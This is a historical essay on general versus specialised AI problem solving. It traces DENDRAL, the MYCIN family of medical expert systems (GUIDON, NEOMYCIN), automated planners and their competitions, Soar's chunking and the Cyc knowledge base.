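DENDRAL's builders found the trade-off again in the program that generated its planning rules. In a 1970 version of the same paper, they pointed out that this program, the Planning Rule Generator, was powerful for ring-free molecules with single bonds and one characteristic group, but useless for all others. They thought molecules with rings might need another rule generator, and wondered whether a further program could generate the rule generators. They suggested that the important thing about human generality may be the ability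 to learn specialties as needed.

### Specialists on a switch

If general methods are weak and specialists are strong, a designer might build a general system entirely out of specialists, with a switch that selects the right one for each problem. This is the "big switch" hypothesis, a phrase that Feigenbaum and his co-authors first heard in a lecture by Newell in 1966. Such a system needs no powerful general method, although something still has to set the switch.

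Its supporters argued that people, the best general problem solvers we know, are weak outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectra. Lindsay and colleagues cite chess research by Simon and Barenfeld, which attributed the difference between experts and novices almost entirely to familiarity with common patterns of pieces. They quote an estimate that an expert knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, about as many as the words a fluent speaker can recognise. Experts learn these patterns through long experience, and their familiarity shows in how quickly they recognise positions and how well they recall them.

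This supports the claim that expertise requires a large amount of domain knowledge. It also fits the observation that expertise transfers poorly between domains, since chess patterns don't help with algebra. It is much weaker support for the idea that knowledge serves a single goal. Players learn chess patterns to win games. If those patterns also help them recall positions, which is a different task, then their knowledge serves a second goal within the same domain.

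DENDRAL's design was a compromise between the big switch and a general problem solver. The Planner had a switch at the front with a position for each chemical family. If the program wasn't told which family a sample belonged to, it guessed the key atom, such as nitrogen or oxygen, and tried the corresponding specialist. If none of the specialist's patterns fitted the spectrum, it guessed again. If there was no specialist for the family, a default position passed the problem to the general methods. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought this might be the most important position.

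Even when the specialists worked well, they depended on the general parts. A specialist could identify a molecule's central group and the masses of the chains around it, but the generator then had to find every way of completing the structure. It could do this because the parts all described molecules as networks of atoms and bonds. A program that only switched between isolated specialists would have needed a separate way of completing structures for each family of molecules.

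### New uses for the parts

Feigenbaum drew the broader lesson from the project that knowledge is power. According to his note on the archived 1971 paper, this generalisation first appeared in print there. DENDRAL supports it in that the program performed well only on families for which it had rules. But Lindsay and colleagues, who include Feigenbaum, also call the generator indispensable. They grant that the project's success, at a time when general systems were failing, does not decide which approach is better.

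The project came closest to a test of retargeting when the team later built an interactive program called CONGEN around a version of the generator that could also handle rings. A chemist gave CONGEN facts about a compound, such as groups of atoms that had to be present, rather than a spectrum to explain. The facts could come from any source, and the program listed every structure consistent with them. Chemists used it to list the possible products of reactions and to find compounds from which marine organisms might make known sterols. Lindsay and colleagues describe it as clearly the most generally useful of the DENDRAL programs.

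They also used DENDRAL to check answers that chemists had published. In an informal study of about a dozen papers, it often found other structures that satisfied the published constraints, although the chemists' answers proved correct in all but one case.

For these new goals, the team kept its methods for generating and describing structures. The Planner's family rules start from the peaks in a mass spectrum, so they couldn't help list the products of a reaction, and a chemist had to supply the constraints instead. With large enough building blocks, CONGEN could handle molecules of about 100 atoms, but it was most useful when it ended with a dozen to a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still virtually unsolved.

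The Predictor developed in a similar direction. Versions from the early 1970s used rules for particular classes of compound. A later version went back to a loose general theory that allowed almost any single bond to break within certain limits, so nobody had to write rules for every class. The general theory was worse at telling similar structures apart, but it could rank candidates from families the team had never studied.

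Few chemists adopted the whole system, but some of its components had other uses. Companies searched drug libraries for compounds that contained a biologically active substance, using the system's algorithms for matching parts of molecules.

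## MYCIN: giving an expert system's knowledge a new purpose

DENDRAL's builders had written the same chemistry twice, once for predicting spectra and once for interpreting them. Their research group at Stanford hoped to avoid this duplication when it built a medical expert system called MYCIN in the 1970s. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter that draws partly on a report by William Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, the group wanted to know whether one body of medical knowledge could serve several purposes.

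MYCIN advised physicians on serious infections, chiefly meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain) and bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). It worked out which organisms might be responsible and recommended drugs. Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan's *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (1979) reports that in two formal evaluations MYCIN's choice of drugs was comparable to that of the infectious-disease faculty at Stanford's medical school. This expertise makes MYCIN a better test than the General Problem Solver, which could change goals easily but was not an expert at anything.

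The group first reused MYCIN's reasoning procedure with other knowledge in place of the medical knowledge, and then reused the medical knowledge for a different goal.

### Reasoning backward from a goal

MYCIN stored most of its knowledge in about 450 if-then rules. Rule 543, for example, has four conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, which means that no laboratory culture has revealed it.
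3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, MYCIN has some evidence for three kinds of bacteria, including *E. coli*.

MYCIN starts from a goal, such as finding the organisms that might be causing an infection, and collects every rule that could lead to a conclusion about it. It then checks each rule's conditions in order. If it can't yet evaluate a condition, evaluating it becomes a subgoal, and MYCIN looks for rules relevant to that subgoal. It keeps working backward until it needs information from the physician.

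*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example in which MYCIN had to establish whether a patient was taking steroids before it could apply Rule 543. Under one rule, a patient whose immune system is not suppressed is not taking steroids. Under another, the immune system is not suppressed if the patient is not a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. MYCIN therefore asked whether the patient was a compromised host. The physician answered no, so MYCIN ruled out steroids and dropped Rule 543 without asking about them. The physician could also type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rules that had led to the question.

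Most medical evidence is uncertain, so each conclusion has a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the conditions count for or against it. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4. Another rule gives it 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic adult with bacterial meningitis. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For an alcoholic patient on steroids, *E. coli* therefore gets 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

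MYCIN scales a rule's support for its conclusion by the certainty of the rule's condition. In one case that Clancey and colleagues describe, MYCIN assigned a certainty of 0.95 to the finding that earlier drugs had partly treated a patient's meningitis. This reduced one rule's contribution to the conclusion that the infection was bacterial from 0.2 to 0.19.

### New knowledge in the same engine

MYCIN's inference engine, the procedure that applied the rules, was separate from its medical knowledge. William van Melle removed that knowledge to create EMYCIN, so that developers could add rules about other subjects. The engine still reasoned backward, combined certainty factors and explained its questions.

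Developers used MYCIN's rule format for PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, and HEADMED, which advised on psychiatric drugs. They also used it outside medicine for SACON, which advised engineers on which programs to run in a large software package for checking whether a structure would fail. SACON used a rule of thumb to estimate, for example, a beam's stress and deflection from its shape, supports and load. It then classified these estimates and matched them to a type of analysis.

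As with the General Problem Solver, the general method transferred, but people had to supply and organise new domain knowledge. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls learning from SACON that experts needed help arranging separately conceived rules into lines of reasoning.

EMYCIN suited problems whose possible answers fit on a short list. SACON chose from about 30 combinations of programs, and MYCIN from a similar number of organisms. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, suggested keeping these numbers in mind when judging whether a problem suits this approach. Design problems often have many more possible answers. Thirty independent yes-or-no choices, for example, allow more than a billion designs, too many to write rules for each one.

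Even some diagnostic problems were too broad for the engine. MYCIN tried every rule that bore on its current goal, which was practical because physicians had already narrowed the problem. Clancey and Letsinger explain in *NEOMYCIN* (1981) that the physician first suspected meningitis and ordered a culture of the spinal fluid. A program that started from a headache and a fever would have to consider injuries, tumours and many other causes, and could not work through all of them from the top down. EMYCIN's engine also had no way to ask a follow-up question when an answer pointed to a new possibility.

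### A tutor built from a consultant's rules

Edward Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN's consultations, suggested in 1974 that the program could also teach. It could present a patient to a medical student, compare the student's questions and conclusions with its own, and discuss the differences. The group expected MYCIN's rules to be sufficient for this and thought the program lacked only teaching skills, such as knowing when to interrupt and what to explain.

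Clancey built the tutor, GUIDON, which was running by early 1979. He left MYCIN's rules unchanged and added about 200 tutoring rules that contained no medical knowledge. He also attached notes to the medical rules, including justifications and references, as Clancey (1979) describes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*.

Before each lesson, MYCIN solved the case and GUIDON examined the record of its reasoning. The student then acted as the consultant, asking for facts about the patient and proposing organisms, while GUIDON estimated which of MYCIN's rules the student had used. In one session a student suspected *Pseudomonas*, which MYCIN had inferred from the patient's burns, from a low white blood cell count and from the fact that the infection began in hospital. The blood count and the hospital infection were also evidence for *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, but the student had not proposed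 either organism. GUIDON inferred that the student had probably considered only the burns, and prompted the student to name the facts that pointed to the missing organisms.

So rules for diagnosing patients also helped diagnose gaps in a student's knowledge. Clancey could also reuse the tutoring rules. He needed only about an hour to get GUIDON teaching from SACON's engineering rules, with small changes to handle differences in how the rules were written.

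But GUIDON could also reject good reasoning. In one trial a student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism, although MYCIN had a rule that used an age between 15 and 55 as evidence for it. GUIDON rejected the reason because MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions and so had drawn no conclusion from it.

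GUIDON could not solve this by accepting every condition in a rule as a reason. The rule about alcoholism also requires the patient to be over 17, so that MYCIN doesn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. A tutor that accepted this condition as evidence would agree with a student who suspected *E. coli* because the patient was an adult. The two age conditions look alike in the rules, and the difference between them had never affected MYCIN's diagnoses.

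### A strategy hidden in the order of clauses

Rule 543 requires all four conditions, so their order makes no logical difference. But because MYCIN checks them in order, it determines whether the patient has meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then whether steroids suggest particular bacteria. If the steroid condition came first, MYCIN could ask the user about steroids before establishing that there was any infection.

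The order therefore contains a sensible strategy, which is to move from general diagnoses to specific ones. MYCIN could follow this strategy but could not explain it to a student, because nobody had stated it. The system did not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The order of the rules themselves, in contrast, had no medical purpose, because MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing and alcohol, and then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The questions about alcohol and removal of the spleen concerned the same organism, but three questions about other organisms came between them. A student who copied MYCIN would learn this arbitrary order along with a good strategy, and nothing in the rules would help the student distinguish the two.

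### Reasons and values inside the rules

Another MYCIN rule is to avoid prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about why this simple rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was right.

The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Most people consider this undesirable, so physicians avoid the drug. The rule includes only the age and the advice, not the reasoning that connects them. This is enough for routine prescribing because that reasoning rarely changes. But if a child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, treating the infection may matter more than avoiding discoloured teeth. A physician who knows the reason can deliberately break the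 rule in such a case, but MYCIN had no basis for deciding when to break it.

The rule combines a fact about chemistry with a judgement about what matters. The chemistry would be just as useful to a researcher designing a safer antibiotic or a forensic scientist explaining why a skeleton had stained teeth, but the advice depends on the goal of treating a child without unnecessary harm.

Some certainty factors mixed facts and values less visibly. Clancey found that in rules about the causes of disease, they generally reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. An expert might give a dangerous organism a higher factor than its frequency justified because failing to treat it could be fatal.

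Suppose two organisms each have a factor of 0.4, but one is fairly common and mild while the other is rare and deadly. A physician choosing drugs may want to cover both, so the equal numbers do no harm. A hospital that used them to predict how many cases of each infection to expect would badly overestimate the rare one. The hospital could not recover the likelihoods from the factors alone, because many combinations of likelihood and importance could produce 0.4. It would have to ask the experts again or count cases.

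### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN. They distinguished four things that a MYCIN rule could combine or omit: the association between evidence and a diagnosis, the *strategy* for deciding what to consider next, the *structure* that relates facts and diseases, and the *support* that justifies the association. For Rule 543, the support is that steroids weaken the immune system, which leaves the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body.

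They studied Tim Beckett, a physician known as a good teacher, to work out the strategy. Beckett often gave advice without medical terms, such as to ask general questions early and to avoid "leaving out the important things on top". NEOMYCIN expressed such advice in *metarules*, rules about how to use the medical knowledge. By 1986 it had 75 metarules, which it applied to a separate classification of diseases and a network of causes.

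One metarule has the program look for a feature on which two possible diagnoses differ and ask a question that separates them. In a sample case, a four-year-old boy had had double vision for 13 days. After a few more answers, NEOMYCIN's possible diagnoses included chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place. NEOMYCIN therefore asked whether the boy had neurological signs that pointed to one part of the brain, and he did not. Because the metarule refers only to features and differences, it could produce a different question for two other diseases.

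The separation also removed repetition. In MYCIN, 40 rules weighed circumstantial evidence when there was no positive laboratory culture, and each had a partner that gave the same evidence less weight when there was one. In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger could state on its own the principle that circumstantial evidence counts for less when there is a positive culture.

In preliminary runs, a small version of NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's and asked fewer questions. Such limited evidence shows only that the separation need not ruin performance. The benefit for teaching was clearer. A later program, ODYSSEUS, used NEOMYCIN's strategy to interpret a series of questions from a student. If the student asked about seizures, for example, ODYSSEUS could list the diseases the student might be checking for and use the surrounding questions to choose between them.

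The reorganisation took many hours of discussion with the people who had originally written the rules, who had to explain what each condition was for. When the group rewrote the metarules and the procedure for applying them in a logic language, NEOMYCIN ran about ten times slower and became hard to maintain. The group went back to the original procedure and compiled the metarules' conditions into ordinary program code, a compromise similar to DENDRAL's compiled rules.

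Clancey later pointed out another drawback of making everything explicit. A metarule might be to ask general questions before specific ones. Its designers could instead specify exactly when this order helps, such as when the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need information about how rare each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry. It would also no longer use this order in situations where it would help but which the designers had failed to list.

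Support for the rules was hard to obtain because physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave slow and tentative reasons. Clancey concluded that they were not skipping steps they knew, and that some had perhaps never learned the underlying explanation. He also doubted that a full causal model would diagnose ordinary cases efficiently, because a physician can rarely observe each step by which an organism entered and moved through the body. NEOMYCIN therefore kept the experts' shortcuts for diagnosis and recorded justifications beside them for teaching.

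### The interaction problem

His own medical programs led B. Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, to reject the usual plan of building one store of knowledge for many different problem solvers to share. He and Tom Bylander later described an *interaction problem*, in which the way people represent knowledge depends on the problem they want to solve and the reasoning they will use. If this dependence is strong, an all-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc's will be hard to build.

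In *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types*, Chandrasekaran compares two programs that both contained a concept called "liver". The diagnostic program, MDX, used its version to decide whether a patient had a liver disease. The other, PATREC, answered questions about patients' records. One of its rules was that a liver is not normal if one of its parts is not normal. If MDX required information about a patient's exposure to anaesthetics and the record mentioned only major surgery, PATREC could infer that the patient had possibly received an anaesthetic. A nurse could make the same inference without training in diagnosis.

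This example shows that different tasks use different facts about the liver, but not that the facts have to be stored separately, since an anatomy textbook can contain both. Chandrasekaran's example of a car is a harder case for sharing knowledge, because both tasks use the same facts. A mechanic who finds a hot engine wants to know the cause, such as a radiator leak, while someone else might want to know what a radiator leak will do. You can't answer the second question with a list of rules that lead from symptoms to faults.

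But a leak makes an engine overheat whether someone is diagnosing the fault or predicting its consequences. Chandrasekaran himself described the two tasks as different searches through a network of causes and effects. The mechanic follows the links backward and needs ways to rule out unlikely causes, while the person predicting consequences follows them forward. Both could use the same network, but each would need more search or extra knowledge to guide the search.

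One of the two main replies to the problem was to accept that knowledge must suit a type of task and to reuse methods for tasks of the same type. Chandrasekaran took this approach in *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, which describes tools for common types of reasoning. Each tool includes a method and a way to represent the knowledge it needs. The classification tool, for example, requires a hierarchy of categories. It tests a general category, then moves on to the subcategories if the category fits or discards the whole branch if it doesn't. He observed that MYCIN's diagnosis was largely classification, while its choice of treatment was closer to selecting a plan.

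Clancey's version was *heuristic classification*. A program first generalises from the data, then uses rules of thumb to match the result to a class of known solutions, and finally narrows the class to a specific answer. MYCIN does this to get from data about a patient to an organism, and SACON does it to get from a description of a structure to a type of analysis. Clancey generalised NEOMYCIN into HERACLES, which kept the diagnostic procedure and accepted new knowledge. He and Tim Thompson used it to build CASTER, which diagnosed faults in iron castings. They had to replace the classification of diseases with one based on the stages of manufacturing, such as making the mould and melting the metal.

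These systems are good evidence that a method can transfer between domains. They provide less evidence about whether knowledge can serve a new goal, because CASTER and NEOMYCIN were both built to diagnose. The other reply addressed that question directly by trying to describe a subject without committing to any one task. By the time of *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Problem Solving* (1991), Chandrasekaran's own laboratory was developing models of how a device's parts produce its functions. It wanted these models to support design, diagnosis, prediction and explanation. Dean Allemang applied the idea to computer programs, using a model of how a program should work both to show that a program was correct and to find errors in one that wasn't.

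### In the knowledge or in the notation?

Much of MYCIN's goal-dependence came from how people had written down its knowledge. The link between steroids and certain bacteria was useful for diagnosing a patient, checking a student's answer and choosing NEOMYCIN's next question. The strategy implicit in the order of the rules' clauses was also useful for teaching once Clancey had stated it separately. If the medical knowledge had been useful only for consultation, GUIDON would have needed new medical rules and could not have identified which evidence the student with the burned patient had missed.

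However, the group could not have obtained the reasons for the tetracycline rule or the likelihoods behind the certainty factors by rewriting MYCIN's rules, because nobody had recorded them in the system. Clancey found that each new use of a system required new distinctions. A program that explained NEOMYCIN's strategy needed the reasons for the order of the metarules, and one that interpreted students' behaviour needed information about which metarules could come in a different order. These additions made the existing knowledge usable for another purpose without replacing it.

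Some knowledge does seem to be useful only for a particular goal. Teachers have long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, so it would mislead a scientist studying the disease, but it still works as a memory aid for students.

GUIDON was also a fairly easy test, because teaching diagnosis requires most of the knowledge that diagnosis does. A goal less similar to diagnosis would have exposed larger gaps, even in NEOMYCIN. NEOMYCIN did not distinguish between types of viral meningitis, because physicians treated them all the same way, with what Clancey described as aspirin and orange juice. A public health agency that wanted to track each virus would have had to add the missing types and find out how to tell them apart.

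## General planners and general knowledge bases after expert systems

In 1977, while researchers at Stanford were building MYCIN, Goldstein and Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described "a shift in paradigm" across the field in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. Early AI had looked for a few powerful techniques, they wrote, but programs that relied on uniform search or logic had proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems. They said the fundamental question was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it. Minsky and Papert (1971) had already contrasted uniform procedures with heuristic knowledge in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

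Goldstein and Papert took their examples from language. In "John tickled the girl with the feather", the feather is probably what John used. In "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", the nose belongs to the girl. The two sentences have the same grammar, so to interpret both correctly a program needs the information that people tickle with feathers and not with noses.

This is a good argument for domain knowledge, but it leaves open whether the knowledge serves only one goal. The fact about feathers would be as useful for writing a story as for understanding one. Goldstein and Papert also wanted to keep general methods and supplement them with know-how about each domain, and they counted general problem-solving schemes as knowledge too.

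### Newell's reply

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the dispute between search and knowledge to 1965–1980 and doubted that it had ended in a paradigm shift. He thought that researchers had broadened the field by building systems with a lot of domain knowledge, and that search kept appearing in those systems except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the systems' knowledge.

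He thought that an intelligent system needs two kinds of search. One explores possible solutions, whose number can grow explosively. The other looks through the system's memory for knowledge to guide the first, and it can be fast because the memory is structured for this purpose. In DENDRAL, the generator did the first kind of search and the Planner did the second.

Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history, and he had indeed worked on general methods since the 1950s. Goldstein and Papert were also defending their own approach, so the performance of later general programs is better evidence than either account.

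His history also complicates the idea that AI began with general programs and then turned to specialised ones. Most of the major early programs tackled a single difficult task, such as chess or balancing an assembly line, which would make GPS unusual for its time. The complaint in the mid-1960s was that these programs were powerful but not general, and could not do common-sense reasoning. Researchers turned to small puzzles, such as the monkey and the bananas, to study this kind of reasoning. About ten years later, expert systems drew attention back to difficult real tasks.

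Money was part of the reason. Newell recalled that in the 1970s the climate in the US government was poor for basic research, and that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main public funder of AI, kept pressing for practical results. Firms wanted applications too. In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called R1 to work out which components each customer's computer order required. A funder or firm that needs a working product within a few years has good reason to choose a specialised program, even if a general one might eventually do more. Real tasks also appealed to scientists, because work that people do for a living is more certain to require intelligence than a made-up puzzle.

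### Planning from a description of actions

Work on general problem solvers continued under the name of *planning*, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot called Shakey. STRIPS used means-ends analysis, as GPS had. GPS needed someone to write a table connecting differences to operators, but STRIPS could work out these connections from its descriptions of actions. Each description listed the conditions the action needed, the facts it made true and the facts it made false. If the goal required a box to be in a certain room, for example, STRIPS looked for actions that could make this true.

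Modern planners use a similar description. Since 1998 most have accepted problems in a shared language, PDDL. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes how a PDDL problem usually comes in two files. The domain file defines the possible actions and the terms for describing states. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A user can give the planner a new goal by editing the task file, without changing the domain file or the planner.

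A planner has to find a plan without trying too many sequences of actions. GPS and the expert systems relied on people for much of their guidance, but a planner can derive its own by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions can make facts true but never make them false.

Suppose an empty van is at a depot, and the goal is to bring a parcel there from a farm. The real plan has four actions: drive to the farm, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. In the easier version, driving to the farm doesn't stop the van from being at the depot, so it is in both places at once. The planner can then unload the parcel at the depot without driving back, so its plan has three actions.

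This *relaxed plan* could not actually be carried out, but its length is a useful estimate of how far away the goal is. The planner can calculate this estimate for each possible first move and try the more promising one. The table also shows what happens if the user wants the parcel at the harbour instead.

| First move | Goal: parcel at the depot | Goal: parcel at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the farm | Estimate 3, really 3 more actions | Estimate 4, really 4 more actions |
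| Drive to the harbour | Estimate 4, really 5 more actions | Estimate 4, really 6 more actions |

The estimates correctly favour the farm for the first goal but are equal for the second, because in the relaxed version a van that starts at the harbour still counts as being there after it drives away. The planner therefore has to search further to find that driving to the harbour first wastes time.

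Relaxed plans are quick to find because the set of true facts can only grow. The planner keeps adding the facts that its actions could make true until it reaches the goal or has no new facts to add. If it reaches the goal, it works backward to find which actions it needed. Finding the shortest relaxed plan can still be hard, so planners usually use a reasonably short one.

The resulting estimate is specific to one goal, like the driver's table of directions to the station. But nobody has to write it, because the planner computes it from a description of actions that serves every goal in the domain. The drawback is that computing new estimates throughout each search takes time.

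No such method makes every problem easy. Tom Bylander, who with Chandrasekaran had described the interaction problem, proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, even for problems in the simple style of STRIPS. This puts planning among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Even writing down a plan can take too long. The Tower of Hanoi requires 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves with *n* discs, which is more than a trillion for 40 discs.

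Bylander's result is about planning problems in general, and particular domains can be much easier. If a van has no fuel limits or deadlines and any plan will do, it can deliver the parcels one at a time. A person can write this into a planner as a rule, so hand-written knowledge could still have a large advantage over a general estimate.

### The competition of 2002

The International Planning Competition tested this in 2002, when three planners with hand-written domain knowledge took part alongside fully automatic ones. Two of these, TLPlan and TALPlanner, searched forward from the starting state and used rules to discard bad choices. In a delivery problem, for example, a rule might forbid a van with spare room from leaving a town where a parcel is still waiting to go elsewhere. The third, SHOP2, used hand-written methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The automatic entrants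 included FF (Fast Forward), which had introduced an influential estimate based on relaxed plans two years earlier.

| Planner | Domain knowledge | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | Hand-written | 894 | 894 | 100% |
| SHOP2 | Hand-written | 904 | 899 | 99% |
| TALPlanner | Hand-written | 610 | 610 | 100% |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 | 87% |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 | 65% |
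| FF, standard problems | None | 284 | 237 | 83% |
| FF, large problems | None | 76 | 70 | 92% |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the organisers offered 904 problems to the planners with hand-written knowledge and 508 to the automatic ones, and each team chose which categories to enter. The success rates still show a clear advantage for hand-written knowledge. FF, an automatic planner, solved 70 of the 76 large problems it tried, so *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) was too pessimistic in describing the large problems as beyond any of the automatic planners.

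TLPlan was also consistently faster than FF in every category they both entered. Long and Fox could not fully explain this, because in several domains the hand-written rules seemed to discard no more states than an estimate like FF's would. One possible reason is that checking a rule takes less time than finding a relaxed plan. The competition's organisers cautioned that programming details could easily account for a tenfold difference in speed.

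The hand-written knowledge did not consistently produce better plans. LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's when actions had fixed durations. In the simplest category, TALPlanner's plans were better than LPG's if several actions could happen at once, but not if they had to happen one at a time.

In one set of satellite problems, the formal goals differed from what the organisers wanted. The formal goals were nearly trivial, such as having each satellite point at a particular target at the end, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF met the formal goals in as few steps as it could and collected no data. TLPlan and SHOP2 did far better because people who understood the problem had written knowledge for them that made the satellites collect data.

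This is an advantage of hand-written knowledge, but it also shows how a goal can become part of the knowledge. One team had mainly tried to make plans finish quickly, and said that with more time it could have improved its results by concentrating on the scoring rule set for each problem. If the scoring rule changed, such a team might have to revise its hand-written knowledge as well as the goal.

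Nobody knows how much work it took to write the rules. The teams had about two months to study new domains, write rules and test them, and one team reported that it would have done significantly worse with less time. *The Hand-coded Planners* (Long 2003) explains that even a fixed time limit would not have made the effort comparable, because the teams differed in size and experience. The results therefore show that hand-written knowledge improved performance, but not that the improvement was worth the effort.

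### General planners since then

Automatic planners have improved a great deal. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 and ran them on modern computers. It used problems from 42 domains, made the older ones harder and allowed each planner 30 minutes per problem. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems. FF, from 2000, solved 537, LAMA, from 2008, solved 644, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. All the planners ran on the same type of hardware, so faster computers do not explain the improvement.

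These planners received no hand-written knowledge of the domains. Lequen and colleagues excluded one family, SGPlan, because they confirmed by inspecting its code that its 2008 entry had unfairly used domain-specific knowledge. This suggests that such knowledge was still useful in 2008, at least for winning a competition.

General planners also perform better in some domains than in others. In the Scanalyzer domain, a planner from 2000 solved all 30 problems, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. A planner from 2002 solved about twice as many satellite problems as recent planners did. Since no single estimate or search method suits every domain, several strong entrants were *portfolio* planners, which combine different planning methods in one program. A portfolio resembles the "big switch" of specialists that DENDRAL's builders discussed, but its components are general planners.

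General problem solving continued after GPS as a separate field with its own competitions. The planner LAMA still came fourth of 22 in one category of the 2023 competition, 15 years after its first version. In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues found that the language model GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 new planning problems, while LAMA solved 204.

### Soar: turning search into rules

Planners of this kind usually start each problem from scratch. In the early 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar, a general problem solver that learned specialised rules from its own searches. It grew out of Laird and Newell's work on a universal weak method.

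Soar applies its rules until they no longer determine what to do next, a state its designers called an *impasse*. It then automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and searches for an answer. It stores the result as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. The rule's conditions come from the parts of the situation that Soar used to find the answer, so the next time those conditions hold, Soar can apply the rule without searching.

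Suppose Soar has to choose whether the van should go to the farm or the harbour. It has no rule for this choice, so it simulates both moves, finds that going to the farm leads to a delivery, and saves the result as a new rule. If its reasoning depended only on a parcel waiting at the farm, the rule can apply to deliveries to any destination. If it also depended on where the parcel was going, the rule will not apply when the destination changes, and Soar will have to search again.

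The team tested Soar on the kind of work that had made expert systems popular. After some friendly taunting from John McDermott, who had built R1, they reproduced part of R1 in Soar. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's history in AI Magazine, the new program began with general knowledge of the task, which took a lot of computation to apply, and chunking compiled this knowledge into efficient, shallow rules. Soar did this as it worked, whereas DENDRAL's builders had needed a separate program to compile their rules.

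A later Soar system learned more than 10,000 rules, and for some applications Soar could find the relevant rules among tens of thousands without slowing down. Gregg Yost developed a language for giving Soar new tasks. With it, he could build particular expert systems at least as quickly as developers using tools designed for the domain.

Soar is therefore evidence that rules with a narrow use can come from a general method and general knowledge. Because the program keeps that method and knowledge, it can still work on a new goal even if some of its rules no longer apply. But someone still has to supply the actions and enough knowledge for the search to succeed. Soar also reproduced only part of one expert system, which is little evidence of how well it would have worked in the many fields where people were building such systems.

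### Cyc: knowledge for no particular goal

Planners are general in their methods and depend on their users for knowledge. Douglas Lenat tried the opposite approach in 1984, when he started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He aimed to collect the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once, without deciding in advance what anyone would use it for.

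Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in their 1987 paper that an expert system fails in an unexpected situation because it has no other knowledge to fall back on. A person can use more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something quite different. They also thought that a program learns most easily when new information is close to what it already knows, so people would have to enter a large amount of common sense by hand before Cyc could learn much of the rest by reading.

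Cyc took far longer to build than the decade Lenat had planned. By 2017 it had taken more than 1,000 person-years and contained about 24.5 million statements and 1.5 million terms. Its developers wrote most of the important knowledge by hand.

Cyc's developers expressed this knowledge in a form of logic, but a general theorem prover was too slow at reasoning over so many statements. They therefore added special-purpose reasoning modules, eventually more than 1,000 of them. One type handles transitive relations, such as "part of". If Cyc contains the facts that a piston is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, the module can derive that the piston is part of the car without a general search for a proof.

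These modules are another example of specialised methods outperforming a uniform procedure. But each module specialises in a kind of inference, and the same one could help a mechanic find a part or a designer estimate a car's weight. So a system can need special-purpose reasoning without needing separate knowledge for each goal.

Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, used Cyc for several unrelated purposes. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped turn researchers' questions about heart patients into precise database queries. In a program for teaching mathematics, it simulated a fellow pupil whose mistakes a child had to correct. The same knowledge base served both goals, though each application also needed its own knowledge and programming. Cycorp published few independent tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from the shared knowledge.

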